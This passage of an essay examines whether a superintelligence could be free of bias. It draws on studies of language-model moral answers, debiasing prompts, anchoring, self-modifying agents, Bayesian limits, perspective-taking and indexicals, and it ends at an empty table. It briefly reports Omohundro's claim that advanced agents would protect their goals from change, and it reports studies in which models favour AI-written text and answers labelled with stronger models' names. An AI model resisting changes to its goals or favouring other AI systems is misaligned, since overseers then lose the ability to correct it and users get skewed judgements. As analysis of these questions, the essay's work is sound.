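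Reasoning models can give very different moral advice from other models. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway tram so that it would kill one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini 99.2 per cent. When the only way to stop the tram was to push a man in front of it, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time. The reasoning model did better than GPT-4o if the norm is to save the most lives, but worse if the norm forbids using a person as a means.

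These percentages may also depend on how the questions are presented. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Researchers therefore need to vary the labels and wording before attributing an answer to a model's moral views.

### Telling a model to be unbiased

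Bini and colleagues tried to reduce bias by telling their models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, though the increase for beliefs was only weakly significant. Adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility did not help on three questions about risky choices. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with advice to avoid the mistakes it described, cut the share of rational answers to those questions by about 29 percentage points. The models seem to have followed the description of human behaviour rather than the advice, much as GPT-4o and Qwen did when given text about loss aversion.

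General warnings can also make a model discuss bias more without identifying the right one. Glover's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* describes an experiment by Wang and Redelmeier, who gave GPT-4 ten medical cases and asked it to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became more than 50 per cent longer and discussed bias over 100 times as often, but only 5 per cent of them identified the right bias. Anchoring came up in 16 per cent, although it was irrelevant to all ten cases. Glover suspects that doctors would have benefited more from the warning, but Fischhoff's experiments give reason to doubt this, because warnings did little for people either.

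More specific instructions seem more promising, but the evidence for them is thin. When Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it. The average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

Adding detail to a prompt can also increase bias. When Knipper and colleagues added context and requests for objective answers to their prompts, answers showing availability bias fell from 28 to 13 per cent. But the models became more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to character instead of circumstances. At one level of detail, such answers rose from 33 to 48 per cent. Knipper and colleagues think the added detail may have drawn attention to the misleading part of the prompt.

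Telling a model to be fair, or having a second model check its work, does not always remove bias. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias from Anthropic's Claude Code but not from OpenAI's Codex. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that a reviewing model corrected many biased medical decisions but left substantial bias in others.

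A user who knows which feature is irrelevant can remove it instead of relying on such instructions. They can hide the names before grading, or ask about the AI bubble without mentioning an investment. Removing the feature is much harder when it is part of the question. Someone who asks Claude whether Anthropic is a good investment can't leave out the company's name. Asking about OpenAI instead wouldn't show whether Claude's answer about Anthropic was biased, because an unbiased adviser might also rate the two companies differently.

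## How far a mind could correct itself

A person who learns of a bias cannot edit their brain to remove it, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its own software. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a sufficiently advanced system would use this ability to make itself more rational, whatever its goals. This is the strongest argument that a superintelligence would escape its biases, because it does not require the system to value truth for its own sake.

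The argument is that almost any goal gives a system some reason to improve its own reasoning, because errors make the goal harder to reach. A chess program that misjudges endgames loses games it could have won, and if it corrects the fault once, it will play better in every later game. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro compares this with the pressures on living things. Rivals in a market or in nature exploit each other's irrational habits, which pushes everyone to lose them, but this pressure works only on flaws that somebody is already exploiting. A system that examined its own design could look for flaws that nobody had exploited yet, and it would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

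### Losing money by acting on one's preferences

Omohundro's standard of rationality combines expected utility theory with Bayes' law. He relies on a theorem showing that an agent departing from this standard can lose resources without gaining anything it values. His simplest example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis.

Suppose she is in Chicago and will pay 10 dollars for any move she prefers. She pays 10 dollars to go to New York, 10 to go on to Memphis, and 10 to return to Chicago. She is back where she started with 30 dollars less, and she still prefers New York to Chicago, so she will pay to make the same trip again. Savings of 3,000 dollars will last for 100 rounds. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

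A trader could do the same to someone who gave the majority answer to both of Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. When the trader describes the options as gains, the person pays a dollar to swap the gamble for a certain 1,500. When the trader then describes the same options as losses, the person pays another dollar to swap back. People with inconsistent beliefs can lose money in a similar way. Someone who thinks tomorrow has a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of being dry should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they lose 20 cents whatever the weather, because only one ticket will pay.

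However, these traps only catch inconsistency. Someone who puts rain at 60 per cent and a dry day at 40 is safe from this one, even if they live in a desert. An agent could remove every circular preference and every contradictory belief and still be badly wrong about the world.

A money pump also needs someone to offer the trades. A traveller who realises that she has paid twice to return to Chicago can refuse the next trade and keep her preferences as they are. A clever agent has a reason to avoid the losses, but it might find it easier to adopt a rule about when to stop trading than to change its preferences.

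*AI prediction case study 5* objects that people are a counterexample to Omohundro's general claim, because they do not maximise expected utility, they seldom try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. A defender of Omohundro can answer that the debiasing studies found this kind of improvement slow and uncertain, and that people might want more of it if they could edit out a bias quickly and reliably. That is plausible, but it makes the incentive to become more rational depend on how easy it is to do so.

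### What a successful repair requires

To correct itself, a mind has to notice an error, find out what the right answer was, judge whether a proposed change works, and end up better off for making it.

Software has an advantage in noticing errors, because a program can run copies of itself on two versions of a question and compare the answers. But it still has to find the right comparison. Suppose a question has 1,000 features that ought to make no difference. Testing each feature and each pair of features would take 500,500 comparisons for that one question. A superintelligence might manage that easily, but an error can also depend on three or more features together, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

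How soon a mind can find out whether it was right, if it ever can, depends on the subject. A chess program learns within hours whether it won, while a forecast about the next century can't be checked for decades. After a unique decision, such as whether to sign a treaty, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A self-correcting mind could therefore be almost faultless at proofs and engineering and still have biases in its political judgement.

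Judging a repair is harder still, because the mind has to use the faculties it is trying to repair. Suppose a mind has made 1,000 errors, 50 of which come from a fault that also stops its checks from finding them. Each check catches 90 per cent of the remaining errors from other causes. Of those 950, about 95 are left after one check, 10 after two and one after three, but all 50 errors from the shared fault remain. More checking would make the mind more confident without finding any of them. To find them, it would need to compare itself, as Bessel did, with observers whose errors differ from its own.

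A mind that judges badly could also make itself worse. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option of modifying itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. Their agent cares less about later rewards, so that one unit of reward at the next step is worth only γ units now, where γ is less than 1. Suppose it sometimes chooses an option that is worse than the best one by up to ε. In the worst case, the value lost by step t is about

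ε / γ^(t − 1),

until there is nothing left to lose.

The reason is that harm in the distant future looks tiny today. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent earns at most 1 unit per step, so its whole future is worth at most 100 units. A change that would destroy all 100 units a little over 900 steps from now looks like a loss of only 0.01 units today. An agent that makes errors of that size might accept the change.

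Tětek and colleagues found that agents with inaccurate beliefs do not deteriorate like this if they choose perfectly given those beliefs, because they never accept a change that looks worse to them. But they may do badly from the beginning. These are worst cases for an agent that can change anything about itself and that no outsider can correct, and most imperfect agents might do much better. Still, Omohundro's argument depends on self-modification being safe for a mind that still has errors to remove, and the 2016 proof covers only a mind without errors.

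Finally, the mind has to gain from the repair, and it would not gain by removing a bias that helps it compete, as overconfidence can. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example of an apparent irrationality that an agent has reason to adopt. An agent known to want revenge, even at its own expense, can deter others from attacking it. The agent also measures any gain by its current goals, which Omohundro expects it to protect from change. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, an agent that cared only about itself would see nothing to repair in its selfishness, unless goals themselves can be mistaken.

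### Why exact reasoning takes too long

Omohundro's condition about resources matters because many problems would take too much computation for any finite mind to solve exactly. For example, a doctor may want to know the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms. Suppose that every disease, symptom and test result is either present or absent, and that each depends on some of the others. Computer scientists draw these dependencies as a diagram called a belief network. The most direct way to apply Bayes' law is to add up the probabilities of every combination of the unknown facts. With 30 unknown facts there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. With 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

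Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every network would therefore also solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Faster hardware does little for the direct approach, because each added fact doubles the work. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about ten more facts in the same time (2^10 is 1,024), and one a million times as fast only about twenty more.

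Approximating the answer is not a general solution either. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* notes that approximate inference is also NP-hard and concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem.

These results are about the hardest networks, though, which may be rare in the world. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that exact methods are much faster on some kinds of network. If 300 facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, about 1,200 multiplications are enough to find the probability of the last. Even when a problem is too hard to solve perfectly, it may be possible to find a very good answer. The economist Herbert Simon used chess to illustrate the limits of computation, since choosing a perfect move would require considering about 10^120 possible continuations. Yet computers beat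 every human player by examining a tiny fraction of them.

So any finite mind must take shortcuts on some problems and will therefore make errors. Those errors need not be biases, because they could scatter evenly around the truth, like the readings of the noisy bathroom scale. To show that a limited mind will be biased, one has to explain why its errors would lean in one direction.

### When another step is not worth the effort

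*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) offers such an explanation for anchoring. When Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they often start from 212 °F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust downwards, but most stop too soon. Lieder and colleagues ask how far a mind should adjust if every adjustment takes time.

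In their model, the mind repeatedly considers a small random change to its current estimate. It always accepts a change that makes the estimate more probable given what it knows. It sometimes accepts a change that makes the estimate less probable, and the bigger the drop in probability, the less often it does so. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. If the mind stops earlier, its estimate is on average approximately

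r^t × anchor + (1 − r^t) × correct value,

where t is the number of steps and r is the share of the error that survives each step. The estimate therefore lies between the anchor and the correct value, and the error leans towards the anchor.

Suppose the anchor is 40 units from the correct value and each step removes 20 per cent of the remaining error, so r is 0.8. The first step removes 8 units, the second 6.4 and the third 5.1. If a step takes effort worth 1 unit of error, the tenth step is worth taking because it removes 1.07 units. The eleventh would remove only 0.86, so the mind should stop after ten. If each step took less effort, the mind should take more steps.

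| Cost of a step | Steps before stopping | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.05 |

The mind stops once 20 per cent of the remaining error is less than the effort of a step, so the remaining error is always less than five times that effort. The error shrinks roughly in proportion as thinking takes less effort, but it never reaches zero. This supports Pearce, since a superintelligence that thought with very little effort would have an anchoring bias too small to matter on this sort of problem.

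A mind would do worse on a harder problem. Suppose each step removed only 1 per cent of the remaining error, and the mind stopped when the next step would remove less than 0.01 units. It would take nearly 370 steps and still be about 1 unit out. It would stop even sooner if it had better uses for its time, and a superintelligence might have many.

The model fits much of what psychologists know about anchoring in people. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol reduce adjustment. Paying people to be accurate makes them adjust further from anchors they thought of themselves, but usually not from numbers an experimenter gave them. Simmons and colleagues found that payment works with both kinds of anchor if people know which way to adjust. In two further experiments, Lieder and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. With both kinds of anchor, people adjusted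 less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. Lieder (2020) argues that availability bias also comes from a rational use of limited time.

The model is better at explaining why people stop adjusting than why they start where they do. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, the number came from a wheel of fortune, which is not a sensible starting point for estimating African membership in the United Nations. Lieder and colleagues reply that a number in a question is usually a clue in everyday conversation. This may explain the habit, but a mind that recognised the wheel as random could start somewhere else with no extra effort. Kraishan's experiment with language models, where longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, also suggests that more thinking helps only if it moves towards the right answer.

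Whether the remaining error counts as a bias depends on the norm. By the norm of accuracy it does, because it systematically leans towards the anchor. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, instead judge a mind by how well it uses its limited computing resources, and by that norm it would be a mistake to keep adjusting.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

A mind with unlimited time could still have too little data, and then a biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Statisticians call an estimate biased if its average over many samples differs from the truth. For a prediction based on a sample,

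average squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Variance is how much the estimate changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. Reducing bias can increase variance, so removing all the bias does not always reduce the error.

Suppose viewers would give a new film 7 out of 10 on average, and their individual scores have a variance of 4. Someone who has read a few reviews wants to predict the next viewer's score. One method is to use the average of the reviews, which is unbiased. Another is to use the midpoint between that average and 6, the usual score for a film. This second method predicts 6.5 on average, so its bias is −0.5, but its variance is a quarter of the first method's. The table gives the three parts of the squared error in the order of the formula.

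| Reviews read | Average of the reviews | Halfway to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.25 + 0.5 + 4 = 4.75 |
| 12 | 0 + 0.33 + 4 = 4.33 | 0.25 + 0.08 + 4 = 4.33 |
| 100 | 0 + 0.04 + 4 = 4.04 | 0.25 + 0.01 + 4 = 4.26 |

The biased method is better with fewer than 12 reviews and worse with more. Its advantage also depends on the film being fairly typical. For a film that viewers would rate 9 on average, moving the estimate halfway to 6 is worse even with two reviews (2.25 + 0.5 + 4 = 6.75, compared with 6).

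Gigerenzer has long defended simple rules on these grounds. One of the best known, "take the best", is for questions such as which of two cities is larger. A person checks clues, such as whether a city is the capital or has a top football team, from most to least reliable. They decide on the first clue that distinguishes the two cities and ignore the rest. With little data, this can predict new cases better than a statistical method that weighs all the clues. The simple rule has more bias, but it has less variance because it is less flexible and so fits fewer accidents of the sample.

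Intelligence does not remove this trade-off. A superintelligence predicting the outcome of a kind of event that had happened only twice would have just two cases to learn from. It might find relevant evidence elsewhere that people would miss, and it could rely less on its prior expectations as evidence accumulated, but relying on them at first would not be a fault. The person who goes halfway to 6 will tend to underrate good films and overrate bad ones, but is still using the evidence about each film.

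### Why a learner needs assumptions

The film example assumes that a new film will probably resemble other films. Without some such assumption, nobody could use reviews of past films to judge a new one. In the 1990s, the mathematician and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general version of this point, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If all possible worlds are given equal weight, every learning method does equally well, on average, on cases outside its training data.

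Suppose it has rained for three days and someone has to forecast the next two. There are four possible outcomes: rain then rain, rain then dry, dry then rain, and dry then dry. A forecaster who expects the rain to continue will get both days right in one outcome, one day right in two, and neither right in the last, averaging one day out of two. A forecaster who expects the weather to change will also average one out of two, and so will one who tosses a coin.

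The result depends on giving all the worlds equal weight, which amounts to assuming that we can learn nothing about the future from the past. We have no reason to think that our world was chosen that way. In our world, wet days tend to follow wet days, so a forecaster who assumes this will do better than one who assumes the opposite. The theorem therefore does not limit how well a superintelligence could learn about the actual world, but it does rule out learning without assumptions. Researchers call the assumptions that let a learner generalise its inductive bias, although they are not a mistake when they suit the world.

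*Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), from the AI company Conjecture, goes further. It describes human cognitive biases as tools that each exploit some regularity of the universe and together add up to general intelligence. This is a fair description of heuristics, but not of the errors they cause. The rule that sharper objects are nearer exploits a regularity, but it also leads people to overestimate distances on a hazy day, and that error has no use. A mind could remove the error and keep the rule by allowing for the haze.

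### A belief that evidence never reaches

A learner might start with assumptions so weak that evidence would soon correct them. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed what researchers call a universal prior, a set of probabilities held before any evidence that covers every pattern a computer program could produce. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its weight, so simple patterns start out more probable than complicated ones.

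But a pattern that takes a one-line program in one language may take a page in another, so the prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice has a limited effect on prediction, because a translator of fixed length lets a program written for one machine run on another. If the translator is 100 binary digits long, a bad choice of machine could give a false hypothesis a head start of up to 2^100 to 1. If the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty and the false one gives each only a 50 per cent chance, each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true one, so 100 observations are enough to cancel the head start.

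In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this guarantee fails when the learner also has to act. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that starts with a universal prior and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but its reasoning has no limits, so a lack of intelligence cannot explain any bias it keeps.

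"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to a world where the agent will receive zero reward forever if it ever departs from a certain rule. As long as the agent obeys, that world looks exactly like the ordinary one, so nothing it observes can count against the threat. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent is 99 per cent sure of the threat. Disobeying then has an expected reward of at most 0.01. If the rule is to predict binary digits in a way that gets only every third one right, obeying earns about 0.33, so the agent obeys forever, even though guessing at random would earn 0.5 in the ordinary world.

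People can get stuck in the same way. Someone convinced that all wild mushrooms are deadly will never eat one and so never discover that some are safe.

Leike and Hutter describe an agent that eventually overcomes any such prior by exploring more than seems worthwhile. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In worlds where no mistake is permanent, a sufficiently far-sighted agent can learn to act well without this extra exploration, but some of the mistakes that matter most to people are permanent.

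Leike and Hutter regard the priors they construct as unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose, but there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. The choice of machine also affects a mathematical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. An AIXI built with one machine's prior can score close to the minimum when the weights come from another machine's prior, so whether a mind counts as superintelligent or stupid could depend on which machine is used to define the measure.

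### Biases unlike ours

These limits give a superintelligence no reason to share particular human biases. A mind with access to accident statistics need not fear snakes more than cars, and with abundant computation it would have little reason to anchor on familiar quantities. It would still need shortcuts and assumptions, but they would suit its own hardware, training and problems. Pearce could therefore be right that evolved human biases would disappear, even if no finite mind can be completely free of bias.

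If an AI replaced human biases with others, the new ones might be harder for people to handle. A short forum post, *Biased AI heuistics*, describes a hypothetical, very capable AI that relies on huge numbers of heuristics unlike ours. In some subjects but not others, for example, it might change its views too quickly in response to new evidence. People understand human biases fairly well and can reason about an ideal agent, but they would struggle to predict a mind like this. The discussion under the post suggests that such an AI might soon remove these heuristics by modifying itself, but it would still have to meet all the requirements for a successful repair.

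Outsiders would have trouble finding these biases too. Psychologists discovered many human biases by asking questions they already knew the answers to. They could not do this with problems that only a superintelligence could solve. They could still ask it the same question in two forms and look for contradictions, but this would not reveal a mistake it made both times.

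## What it means to be unbiased between perspectives

Pearce imagined a superintelligence that could access every first-person perspective and weigh them all impartially. To be unbiased in that sense, a mind would have to meet three distinct requirements. It would have to know accurately how things seem to others, which psychologists call perspective-taking. It would have to describe the world without privileging its own position. It would also have to give equal interests equal weight, whoever has them.

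A person can do any one of these without the others. A medieval swindler might have understood his victims perfectly while believing that the Sun went round the Earth and not caring what they lost. A modern astronomer can describe the planets without giving the Earth a special place, but misread his wife's moods and keep the best of everything for himself. A medieval monk might have shared his bread equally with all his visitors, counting their hunger the same as his own. He would have believed that the Earth was at the centre of the universe, and he might never have noticed that bread made one of his visitors ill.

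Perspective-taking and detached description both answer to the norm of accuracy, but equal weight answers to a moral one.

### Where children and adults start

Psychologists often study perspective-taking with a set of shelves. A listener sits on one side, and a "director" on the other side asks the listener to move objects. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so he cannot see what is in them, and the listener can tell which ones. If the director asks for the top vase, and the highest vase is in a closed compartment, he must mean the next one down.

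Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tracked adults' eye movements as they followed a director's instructions to move objects, some of which the director could not see. The adults considered the objects hidden from the director and occasionally picked one up, though they also used what they knew about the director's view to correct themselves.

Nicholas Epley, Carey Morewedge and Boaz Keysar then compared children with adults in *Perspective taking in children and adults* (2004). Eye movements showed that both groups were equally quick to interpret an instruction from their own point of view, but adults were faster to correct this and look at the object the director meant. This suggests that adults generally behave less egocentrically than children because they correct their first interpretation faster, rather than because they start from the other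 person's perspective.

Suppose children and adults both look first at the hidden vase 60 times in 100. If children fail to correct themselves in a third of those cases and adults in a tenth, children will reach for the wrong vase 20 times and adults 6 times. Someone who counted only the mistakes would think adults were much less egocentric, although both groups looked first at the hidden vase equally often.

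This looks a lot like anchoring, with one's own view as the anchor. Epley, Keysar and colleagues, in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that people took longer to say that someone else would see a thing differently than to say that the other person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their estimates more egocentric, and rewards for accuracy made them less so. The formula for step-by-step adjustment from an anchor therefore applies here too. Suppose a woman rates the sarcasm of her own email at 9 out of 10, and the reader would rate it at 4. If each step removes 20 per cent of the error, her estimate of the reader's rating will be 6.6 after three steps and 4.5 after ten.

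On this account, a more able mind would still start from its own view but would correct it faster and further, as with other anchors.

Other researchers doubt that the first interpretation is purely egocentric. *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution* found that children of five and six were already sensitive to what their partner could see while working out what an instruction meant. *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults* tested 136 people, both adults and children aged 6 to 10. All age groups found it harder to judge another person's view when it differed from their own, and this interference did not shrink with age, even though overall performance improved. But people also found it harder to judge their own view when the other person's was different, so they must have been taking in both.

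Part of the difficulty may be that it is hard to ignore an object in plain sight, whatever the reason for ignoring it. Adults make similar mistakes when they have to follow an impersonal rule, such as not to choose anything in front of a screen, instead of considering another person's view. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel and Cole, 2025) suggests that practice may help. As the title implies, the bias can also reverse, and leaning too far towards the other person's view is an error too.

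### Less egocentric but no more accurate

The shelves make correction unusually easy because the listener can see which compartments are closed, whereas nobody can see another person's thoughts directly. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments testing whether telling people to adopt someone else's perspective helps them judge that person's thoughts and feelings. The instruction made people less egocentric but not consistently more accurate. Learning the other person's perspective by talking to them did improve accuracy.

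A man choosing a film for his wife might set aside his own love of thrillers and pick a musical when she wants a documentary. His guess no longer leans towards his own taste, but it is still wrong, and more reflection won't fix it because he lacks the information. A superintelligence would face the same limit with anyone it knew little about. Pearce avoids the problem by assuming direct access to every perspective, which would supply the missing information, but intelligence alone might not provide that access.

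Judging other people more accurately does not necessarily make anyone kinder to them. Two flatmates who each claim to do 70 per cent of the washing-up could correct their estimates by thinking about what the other one does. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) point out that people can only take their attention off their own contributions by putting it on other people's. This reduces overclaiming in groups, but in their experiments the members who had contributed most were then less satisfied and less keen to work with the group again.

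### Taking the Earth out of the centre

The best-known example of people no longer treating their own position as special comes from astronomy. About every 26 months, Mars reverses its usual eastward motion against the stars for two months or more, then moves eastward again. In the second century, Ptolemy explained this by assuming that the Earth was stationary and that Mars moved around a small extra circle, which made its path loop. In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus explained it by proposing that the Earth moves.

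Let M be the position of Mars and E the position of the Earth, both measured from the Sun. An observer on the Earth sees Mars in the direction

M − E,

so any movement of the Earth changes where Mars appears to be. The Earth travels at about 30 kilometres a second and Mars at about 24. When the Earth passes between Mars and the Sun, both planets are moving the same way, and the velocity of Mars relative to the Earth is 24 − 30 = −6 kilometres a second. Mars seems to go backwards because we are overtaking it. The timing fits as well. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the Sun, so the Earth laps it every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years, or about 26 months.

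Copernicus explained the same observations as Ptolemy by accounting for the observer's own motion. The loop that Ptolemy had built into the path of Mars came from the Earth's motion, much as the 1.04-second difference between Walbeck's times and Bessel's came from the astronomers rather than the stars.

Ptolemy's followers had evidence that the Earth stood still. If it moved, nearby stars should have shifted slightly over the year, and nobody could detect a shift. Bessel was among the first to measure one, in 1838, and it was only about a third of an arcsecond, roughly the width of a small coin seen from more than ten kilometres away. Poor instruments held the older astronomers back at least as much as self-importance did. Copernicus did not find the true centre of the universe either, since the Sun orbits the centre of the galaxy.

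The change of view also did not affect anyone's interests. A king could accept that the Earth was one planet among several without concluding that he was no more important than anyone else.

### How far can detachment go?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed this kind of progress in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that a view is more objective the less it depends on the position and make-up of whoever holds it. In his account, people reach a more objective view by stepping back from their current one and forming a new one that includes it and explains how it arose. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. A thermometer measures it at 30 degrees, and the physics of heat explains why it feels different to each hand.

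Humans can allow for the peculiarities of their species as well as those of one person, for example by describing light in terms of wavelengths, which no creature sees as such. However, anyone who steps back from their own viewpoint still relies on their own mind, and its abilities shape the new view. Nagel accepts that humans may be unable to conceive of some of reality.

He also argues that a fully detached physical description would be incomplete. It could include everything that happens in a bat's ears and brain as the bat finds a moth by echo, and still leave us ignorant of what this is like for the bat, even though the bat's experience is as real as its ears. This is why Pearce requires a full-spectrum superintelligence to understand experience from the inside. Describing the world without a point of view is different from knowing how it seems from every point of view. Success at the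 first could even hinder the second, because a mind that took the physical description to be the whole truth might dismiss what it had left out.

Nagel raises a further difficulty. A complete description of the world that favours no one's position would list every person, including Thomas Nagel, with all his properties and experiences. It would still seem to leave out the fact he would express by saying "I am Thomas Nagel".

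### The shopper with the torn bag

Another philosopher, John Perry, had shown why this missing piece matters for action. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) begins with Perry pushing his trolley along a trail of sugar in a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the leaking bag. The trail got thicker each time he circled a tall counter, and he eventually realised that the sugar was coming from his own trolley.

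John Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn bag was making a mess. But he stopped looking for that shopper only when he formed a belief he would express as "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no description of him can replace the word "I" here. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him look in his trolley unless he also believed that he was John Perry. If there had been mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he might have taken his reflection for another shopper and thought "he is making a mess". That belief would have been about the right man, but Perry would have walked faster to catch up with him instead of checking his own trolley.

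"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who uses it and when or where. "Now" and "this" are also indexicals. A professor knows all morning that his meeting starts at noon, but he sits in his office until he realises that it starts now. The author of a hiking guide is lost beside a lake. He knows the best way out from each of the lakes nearby, but he doesn't move because he can't tell which one he is looking at. Perry imagines giving him a true-or-false exam before and after he works it out. His answers would change only for statements that contain an indexical, such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me."

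A complete map is therefore no use to someone who cannot find their own position on it. Perry distinguishes what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it, and does not conclude that each person has access to private facts. Everyone ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will check their own trolley, but each has a belief about a different person. Anyone can believe that Perry is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in that state.

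### Two gods who know everything

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) bears on whether a mind with perfect knowledge would still need a standpoint. It describes two gods who know every truth about their world, yet neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

David Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. Learning facts rules worlds out, but a believer also has to work out which inhabitant of the world they are. What is still open for a believer is then a set of pairs (w, i), where w is a world and i is someone who lives in it. Each god has narrowed the worlds down to one, and two pairs remain:

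(w, the god on the tallest mountain) and (w, the god on the coldest mountain).

No further fact about w could rule out either pair, because the gods already know them all.

Their ignorance would affect what they should do. Suppose both gods know that an avalanche is about to hit the tallest mountain. Being caught in it does 10 units of harm, and moving away does 1. Each god gives himself an even chance of being the one in danger, so he expects 5 units of harm from staying and should move. One of them will move needlessly, although neither has overlooked any fact about the avalanche, the mountains or the gods.

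Lewis suggests that the trouble may come from their having an "equally perfect view" of every part of their world, so that they cannot identify the perspective they view it from. Pearce describes a very similar mind. If a superintelligence had access to every first-person perspective and nothing marked any of them as its own, it would not know which hands it could move. To act on its knowledge, it would need to know at least which perspective was its own.

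Some philosophers think these puzzles prove much less than Perry and Lewis supposed. In a 2013 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes this claim and rejects it. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that if thinking is a kind of computation, there can be no indexical thoughts.

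The sceptics' main argument is that people can always think of one thing in two ways without realising it is the same thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but does not believe that Clark Kent can. Perry's confusion in the supermarket was similar, they say, and its being about himself adds nothing special. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone cannot settle cases like Perry's. Lois needs only to hear that Clark Kent is Superman, but telling the gods that the one with the manna lives on the tallest mountain would not help, because they already know it. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still holds that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he originally meant.

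Much of the dispute is about what to call the link between knowledge and action. Suppose a warehouse robot's software sends every order addressed to "unit 7" straight to its wheels. The robot needs no word for "I", which supports the sceptics. Perry's defenders can answer that the wiring does the job of "I", because a copy of the same software in unit 8 would obey orders meant for unit 7. Both sides can agree that, even with a complete list of orders, no robot moves until something connects an order to a particular set of wheels.

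Having this kind of standpoint does not violate any norm. A doctor on a crowded ward has to know which patient is in front of her, and she may treat him first because she can reach him soonest, while still counting every patient's pain equally.

### When a standpoint distorts a judgement

A standpoint becomes a source of bias when it influences a judgement to which it is irrelevant. Myside bias is the familiar human case. For language models, the closest equivalent to a standpoint may be a style of writing. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer things that a model has described.

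They collected the descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own versions and also served as judges. In each test, a model saw a human and an AI description of the same item, presented as if they described two competing items, and had to recommend one.

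An AI description might be better than a human one, so the experiment needed controls for quality. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote from this list so that both versions would offer the same information. For the papers, the models received the full text without its abstract, and a target length to stop them from writing two or three times as much as the human authors. Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, to choose between the descriptions without knowing their source. If people chose the AI descriptions as often as the models did, the models' preference might just reflect better writing.

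The table shows how often people and models chose the AI description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
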